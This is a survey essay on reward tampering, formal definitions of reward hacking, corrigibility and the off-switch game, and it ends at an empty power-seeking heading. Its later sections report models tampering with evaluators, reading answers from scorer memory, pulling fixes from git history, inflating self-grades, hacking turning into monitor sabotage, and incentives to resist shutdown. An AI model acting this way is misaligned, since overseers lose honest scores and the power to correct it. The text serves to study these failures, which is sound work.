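Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces or delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical machine that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. The machine works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

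Many researchers count tampering as a kind of reward hacking, since a tampering agent also scores well without doing the task. A better scoring rule would have prevented the boat's reward hacking, but it may not prevent tampering, because a machine that can replace its reward function can replace a good one too. Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, because it can occur even under a correct reward.

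### Corrupted reward channels

Academic work on tampering began mainly at the Australian National University (ANU) and DeepMind. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value, and they constrained its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. A year later they wrote a more general account with three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Shane Legg.

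Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave each state s two rewards. The true reward r(s) reflects what the designers want, and the agent sees only the observed reward r̂(s). A corruption function C connects them:

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s))

In most states C leaves the true reward unchanged. But if a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading of 1, C turns every true reward into 1 in that state. The same notation covers the boat in the lagoon and an agent that hijacks its reward channel, so the 2017 framework groups hacking and tampering together by design.

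Everitt and colleagues then asked whether an agent could learn not to be misled by the corruption. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.9 in the original has a true reward of 0.1 in the mirror image, where the corruption function compensates so that the observed rewards are identical. An agent therefore cannot tell the two apart and behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments always add up to the same total, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but the reward for baking cakes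 could be the false one instead.

An agent therefore needs some other source of information, or some limit on the corruption. One remedy is to give it feedback about a state from outside that state, so that it does not have to judge the shower by the reward it observes there. Another is to have it choose at random among high-scoring states instead of seeking the best one, which works if legitimate high scores greatly outnumber corrupt ones. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* later made a related argument. If people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, an agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent.

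### How a changed objective removes the incentive to tamper

The 2019 preprint on tampering appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2021. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter listed both DeepMind and ANU as affiliations, and Ramana Kumar and Krakovna listed only DeepMind. The paper did not come from the Berkeley, Cambridge, NYU or Oxford groups, although it draws on Armstrong's earlier work with Orseau. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter had already classified the sources of misalignment in RL agents and described ways to remove each one.

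The main example is a small grid with one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push around. The reward at each step is

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. The program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. One square represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent passes. Two other squares each flip a setting between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on them.

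An ordinary RL agent maximizes its observed reward by making both settings +1 and pushing all three objects into the goal area. It then observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 at each step, but the reward under the intended settings is 1 − 2 = −1.

Everitt and colleagues analysed this with a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decisions as squares, the rewards it maximises as diamonds and everything else as circles. Solid arrows show what can directly affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Let A_1 be the agent's first action, S_2 the resulting positions of the objects, Θ_2 the reward settings after that action, and R_2 the next reward. Two paths connect the action to the reward:

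A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

The agent can earn reward by moving objects (the upper path) or by changing the settings (the lower path). An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to a reward it maximises. Θ_2 lies on such a path, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with it. The diagram cannot show whether it does, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

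The remedy is to change what the agent maximises. An ordinary agent adds up future rewards as the future settings will calculate them. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should instead judge future states by its current reward function. At time k, the objective changes from

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

with both sums running over later times t. For the first action, R_2 now depends on S_2 and Θ_1. The arrow from Θ_2 to R_2 disappears, and the agent cannot change Θ_1 because those settings were in place before it acted.

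A longer path survives:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

New settings would change the agent's next action, A_2, and therefore the later state, S_3. The agent still evaluates S_3 by its original settings, so an agent that plans for this change has an incentive to protect them. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks.

Everitt and colleagues removed this path by making the agent plan as if its current settings would govern all its later actions, an idea they adapted from work by Orseau and Armstrong. Θ_2 then has no path to any reward in the objective, so the agent has no reason to flip the settings or avoid the user. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

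This result requires the reward settings to be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read them, an agent might rewrite its settings to persuade the others that it would cooperate. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings in force at the time.

Even then, an agent could leave its reward function alone and feed it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopted Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and none of these designs improves a badly written reward function.

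A commenter on the forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* raised a more basic objection. RL algorithms already choose actions using a current value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, and that estimate can favour tampering. For example, a value function built from a language model might rate a command highly because it is described as producing an amazingly good feeling. The objection is fair for learned estimates, since the *Synthese* proof covers agents that correctly maximise a specified objective and leaves open how to train one.

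### Unhackable rewards

The universities contributed more to the theory of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Joar Skalse (Oxford), Nikolaus Howe (Mila and the University of Montreal), and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger (Cambridge), gave the first formal definition. It draws less directly on forum ideas than the goal misgeneralization paper does. It cites an Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano, but only on whether a reward should describe a narrow task or human values in general. For the underlying problem it cites Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that optimising a measure tends to make it a worse measure.

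Let J_1(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R_1, and J_2(π) its total under R_2. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

If R_1 is the proxy used in training and R_2 is the true reward, the pair is hackable when some change in policy improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when the designers prefer one, but it can't score the worse one higher.

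Skalse and colleagues illustrated this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward for cleaning each room is 1. One proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, and another rewards only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

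The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true reward ranks them in reverse. The proxy (1, 1, 0) ranks these two policies equally. It never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms, because the kitchen, which it leaves out, is worth no more than either room it counts.

A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also go wrong. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

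These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, that policy has an expected reward of 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy (1, 1, 0). Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The true reward therefore ranks the kitchen policy higher, while the proxy ranks the coin-toss policy higher, which makes the previously unhackable proxy hackable.

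The main theorem generalises this. If the available policies include an open set, roughly a region in which every small adjustment of the probabilities is also possible, a pair can be unhackable only if the two functions rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

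J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a)

where F_π(s, a) counts those occasions, with later ones counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function ranks the points by how far they lie in one direction. If two reward functions point in different directions and the points fill a region, some small step moves forward in one direction and backward in the other. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy does not help, because these still fill a region. Nor does considering only policies that are almost free of randomness.

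If the list of policies is finite, there are gaps between the points that represent their visit counts. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two policies differ in their visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, found that the proof also requires that the points do not all lie on a single line. On a line, any reward function that gives two different points the same score gives every point the same score. The correction is minor, and the 2026 paper recovered the main theorem by a different method. It also extended the idea to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, where even a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety.

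### Hacking by more capable agents

Pan was at Caltech, and Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt were at Berkeley. Their ICLR paper came out several months before the formal definition and was purely experimental. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic control, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too few places. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored the agents by the true reward.

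Pan and colleagues mainly asked whether more capable agents hack more. They varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation. They separately varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents grew more capable. Under four of these five, the fall was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour, which they called a phase transition.

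In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true aim was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic and slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp did not move.

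Hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including for fully trained agents. Correlation describes the situations an agent usually encounters, but optimisation can push the agent toward unusual ones where the two rewards diverge.

Some of the failures depend on whose interests define the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks lowered patients' medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. They scored this as misalignment for a patient who wants the cheapest care, though a patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the safer treatment.

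A bad proxy did not always cause harm. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also collected more of the game's ordinary points as they grew more capable, because they passed more checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could spot reward hacking without access to the true reward, by comparing each agent's choices with those of a trusted agent of moderate ability. One detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45.2% of the time in the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. Every detector they reported in detail scored below 60% on at least one task.

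### What the formal work ruled out

In informal arguments about wireheading, people often inferred that an agent would seize its reward signal from the fact that it maximises reward. The influence diagrams showed that this inference needs another premise about which reward the agent maximises. In the same grid, equally capable agents either tamper with the settings or leave them alone, depending on their objective.

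The theorem on hacking also means that a designer cannot reward a narrow task such as washing dishes and be sure that improvement at the task will never conflict with broader human values. Unless the narrow reward ranks every policy exactly as those values do, some improvement on it makes the outcome worse by those values. Skalse and colleagues concluded that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

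Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledged. It counts a conflict between any two policies, however unlikely training is to produce them. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishes and well on human values. The possibility of such a robot makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though it is no cause for concern. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked, and Skalse and colleagues noted that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking. The results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

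Later researchers have found the definition more useful for small sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but particularly strict. The paper's guarantee of unhackability applies to only two policies, a trusted reference and the best policy for the repaired reward.

The theory made Armstrong's problem easier to state but did not solve it. To define tampering, a person must still decide which part of the environment is the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate. An ordinary description of states, actions and rewards does not determine either, and Skalse and colleagues called the line between gaming a reward and tampering with it somewhat imprecise.

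### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The evaluation group METR found all these behaviours in language models working as software agents. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, whose output a scorer would compare with the correct answer. The model exploited the reward as written by writing code that found the answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. It also disabled the timer. On another task it tampered with the evaluator, replacing the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

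o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs across METR's general set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. The model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which may have made the score easier to manipulate, and those tasks were also harder.

Unlike the boat, o3 could often recognise what it was doing. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR varied the instructions and ran each version 20 times. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. These samples are small, but they give little support to the view that clearer instructions would solve the problem.

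METR cautioned that cheating on an evaluation is not strictly reward hacking, because the model receives no reward for its score, but it is evidence of what the model learned in training. Two papers from November 2026 describe the training itself. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that developers often build programming tasks from real fixes to public software. They copy a project, reset it to its state before the fix, and reward the model if its version passes the tests, but the copy may still contain the real fix.

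*Maco-RL* (2026) reports models exploiting such leaks during training. On one task, a model used a standard command to retrieve the fix from the project's history. Others copied working code from leftover build files or a duplicate directory. The developers deleted these sources, isolated the test files, and restored the original tests so that a model's edits could not affect its score. In the 2022 theory's terms, deleting the answers shrinks the set of available policies, and protecting the tests blocks a path to the reward process.

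Smaller experiments have isolated the incentive to manipulate a grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. When the grade a model gave its own work determined its reward, grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarisation. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence remained.

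*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, collects evidence that reward hacking has grown more elaborate. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The research group Transluce examined ordinary users' coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success or evading oversight in nearly 2% of them.

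The evidence linking capability to reward hacking is less consistent than in Pan's simulations. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench test showed a similar trend, except for Claude, while in SpecBench more capable models tended to hack less. Models from different companies also differ in their training and safeguards, whereas Pan and colleagues could change a network's size and keep everything else the same.

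Anthropic found that a model which learned to hack its training tasks also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from complex tasks. Penalising hacks whenever a monitor detects them can teach a model to hide its reasoning and keep hacking, so METR suggested using a detected hack to repair the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

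## Corrigibility and the off-switch game at Berkeley

Developers who find that a system is pursuing the wrong goal will want to switch it off and fix it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether a highly capable agent would let them. An agent can usually do more for its goal while it is running, so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent would have this reason even without a survival instinct, and even if it understood that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal.

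Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must stay correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Three of the four researchers worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Armstrong, was at Oxford. They formally stated the idea in a paper presented at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, before anyone at Berkeley took it up.

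### Why simple fixes fail

The paper focuses on a small case called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to combine two utility functions, one that describes the agent's normal work and one that rewards shutting down. The agent should shut down if the programmers press the button and do its normal work otherwise. It should not try to cause or prevent the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

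As an invented example, suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on. If it would get 4 units for shutting down, it has a reason to block the shutdown button or mislead the people near it. If it would get 20, it has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Giving it exactly 10 removes both incentives, but that number must change whenever the utility it expects from carrying on changes.

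Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it. Soares and colleagues tested a version that adjusts the payment for each first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here U_N is the utility from normal work and U_S the utility from shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), so it expects the same total either way. The agent shuts down on command, but until then it behaves exactly as if it were sure that nobody will press the button. It therefore will not give up any utility to make the machines it builds obey the button.

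The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The coin has then landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

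Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for tricks that the penalty didn't cover. They compared such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

"Corrigibility" also deals briefly with an idea that Berkeley would soon adopt, making the agent uncertain about its utility function. In its example, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by voicing dissatisfaction. The agent would gladly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

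### Assistance games

The Berkeley researchers started from inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring rewards from behaviour in Russell and Ng's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave two reasons why this method would not align a robot with a person. First, a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, so it does not allow for teaching. For example, a person who makes coffee quickly while a robot watches does not show it where the spare coffee is.

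They proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The state is s, the person's and robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each possible θ, which it updates by watching the person. Because they share a reward, both gain when the robot learns about θ, so the person has a reason to teach it.

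In the paper's example, a person makes two office items and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would, if working alone, make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

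Assistance games have their own academic origins. Alan Fern and others had already modelled an assistant that does not know its user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but nothing from MIRI or the forum, so their paper is not an example of a forum idea turned into a machine learning paper.

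### The off-switch result

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers applied this framework to shutdown. They did cite the MIRI paper, and described their model as "similar in spirit" to its shutdown problem. In the model, a robot can take a proposed action at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

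Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability p | 10(1 − p) | −10p | 6 − 10p |

The last entry comes from

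0.6 × 10(1 − p) + 0.4 × (−10p) = 6 − 10p

Deferring beats acting at once when 6 − 10p is greater than 2, which means p must be below 0.4. With a perfectly rational person, deferring is worth 4 more than the next best choice. The general theorem gives the same figure. For an action of value U, the gain from deferring to a rational person is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

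which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad.

The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the action's value. If the person decided by tossing a coin, p would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1, so the robot would have no reason to keep its off switch.

The robot's incentive to defer also depends on its uncertainty. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − p) from deferring. The two are equal if the person never errs; otherwise, deferring is worse. A robot certain that the action is worth −10 gets 0 by switching itself off and −10p by deferring. It gains nothing by deferring in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not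 give the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if those corrections were random.

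Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Carey's faulty robot

These results assume that the robot's model of the person is sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) asked what happens when that model contains a programming error. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Carey was then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New paper*, and MIRI funded the work.

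In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ. An order to shut down can only change that belief, so the robot ignores the order. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which adds 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person faces an expected loss under any strategy.

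Carey then forced the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person could ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown. This earned 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoided the situation in which the button worked whenever it could. A large reward for shutting down made working robots shut down as well. Utility indifference succeeded if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off and failed if it left the robot slightly better off, for example by giving it spare parts.

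Berkeley researchers had proposed a safeguard for robots with a bad model of the person they serve. The robot would obey every order for a trial period and check how well its model predicted the orders. If the predictions were poor, it would defer to the person permanently. Carey replied with an example of a robot whose software treats two different actions as the same, though one is better than the other. The robot perfectly predicts that the person will choose this "single" action, so it passes the trial. It then always performs the worse of the two.

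Carey acknowledged that a shutdown button works only if some part of the system works, so the disagreement is about how much of it must. The off-switch theorem needs a sound prior, reward function and model of human behaviour. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if much of the rest of the system was wrong. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the model as a subject for future work.

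### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even to a robot with no bugs. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, starts from a case where uncertainty does seem to make an AI accept shutdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has two equally likely theories of what people want. Pursuing the right one scores 10 and pursuing the wrong one scores 0, so a guess is worth 5 on average. A compromise scores 3 under either theory. If the AI shuts down, people will look after themselves and score 6, which makes shutdown the best of these options.

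But the AI could avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then score close to 10. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

"The Off-Switch Game" had described this weakness as an important limitation. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. If the robot in the table could investigate with a 10% chance of error, while the person errs 20% of the time, investigating would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 and deferring 6 − 2 = 4.

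How bad this is depends on the AI's prior over what people want. If the prior includes their real preferences and the AI learns well, it will resist shutdown mainly when people would be better off with it running. If the prior leaves out their real preferences, more evidence will only make the AI settle on a wrong answer.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this point in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell thought MIRI's argument depended on an absurd prior, such as one that gave zero probability to everything except covering the universe with paperclips in one of three colours. He argued that if the prior were only slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would still be far better off than without the AI. He added that an AI would ask permission even to keep observing, unless it was sure this was harmless.

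Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule that people knew how to state to end up far from human values. Even an AI with a perfect rule would not let people correct it, though they would never need to. If the programmers had left out a line of code, they could not add it later.

Russell is right that a broad enough prior avoids the paperclip case, but no one in the exchange described one that is also practical to use. Carey had already pointed out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real systems will need shortcuts, any of which could exclude the truth. A narrow prior can also do harm without superintelligence. If the robot in the table wrongly assigns probability 1 to the action being good, it has a reason to disable the switch whenever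 the person might err, even though acting is really worth only 2.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later forum post, likewise concluded that the result is highly sensitive to its assumptions. It also suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since nearly corrigible behaviour may still prevent the worst outcomes.

### A nearby problem

The announcement for a Cambridge seminar, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, listed the MIRI paper, the Berkeley paper and Carey's reply, and mentioned disagreement over whether inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee corrigibility in every case. Part of the disagreement is about what corrigibility requires. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that people can still correct when they have made a mistake in designing how it decides what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed when an agent without such a mistake should let a person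 overrule it.

Both requirements favour deference when the robot's uncertainty is accurate and the person is reliable. They conflict when the robot judges the person to be unreliable. In the off-switch game, the robot should then ignore the person's attempt to switch it off, as with the toddler in the car. The MIRI researchers wanted their agent to let its programmers switch it off even then, because its judgement of them might be faulty.

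"The Off-Switch Game" covers one part of corrigibility, the incentive to disable the off switch, and only for agents that are uncertain in the right way. It improves on utility indifference, which at best gives an agent no reason to resist, by finding conditions under which an agent prefers to keep its off switch. It does not cover deception, broken safety measures or the building of new agents, and it does not answer the 2015 objection to uncertainty.

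### What the assistant knows and the person does not

Later researchers relaxed the game's assumptions one at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised its treatment of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and their colleagues on the 2024 paper are all listed under CHAI.

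In the main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person sees | Assistant sees old code | Assistant sees new code |
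|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

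The obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues proved that this can happen to the best assistant when the person has somewhat more information or the assistant has somewhat less. Limited communication between them can have the same effect. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, however, the assistant can always defer without loss. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, so a designer who looked only at performance would not notice that the assistant defers less. The model also assumes that asking carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, an assistant with only slight doubts may do better to act without asking.

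### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger ones solvable, including a cooking task in which a robot has to infer the recipe. But it concluded that value alignment in the real world remained far off.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why teaching matters by describing a limit on what a robot can infer from someone who acts as if alone. Suppose a person who wants tea always starts with the kettle, while a person who wants coffee is equally likely to start with the kettle or the grinder. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a robot that sees the person reach for the kettle can be only two-thirds sure that they want tea, however rational they are.

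*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper that appeared at ICML, is the largest attempt so far. An assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier work had fewer than 20 goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

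A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action to fix this. Their network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, uses these predictions to choose what to build.

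Training the assistant required a simulated person. Programs that only maximised reward built much faster than people do, while those that only imitated people built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to how people build. Working with this simulated builder, the assistant completed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert completed about 3%.

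Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game. They proposed extending their approach to language models, for example by rewarding a coding assistant for passing tests that its user cannot see.

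The experiments measured helpfulness and did not include any attempt to switch the assistant off. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, to give the standard method a clearer signal. They warned of a related danger, that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

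## Power-seeking: an informal argument as a conference theorem

Research on the off switch began from the assumption that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. This is one case of a broader claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that a few intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. These aims include staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing changes to the final goal. Steve Omohundro argued for this informally in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In 2012 Bostrom stated the claim in its best-known form and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these aims.

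Turner (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, illustrated the idea on the forum with three imaginary machines, whose goals were paperclips, a blue webcam pixel and people who look happy. All three would do better by resisting shutdown and acquiring computing power. Sceptics replied that such arguments project human instincts onto machines. In a debat that year among well-known AI researchers, Tony Zador said that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost no scenarios. Turner pointed out that this was a claim about what proportion of an AI's possible objectives would make a given action optimal, which one can calculate in a simple enough model.

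### From the forum to NeurIPS

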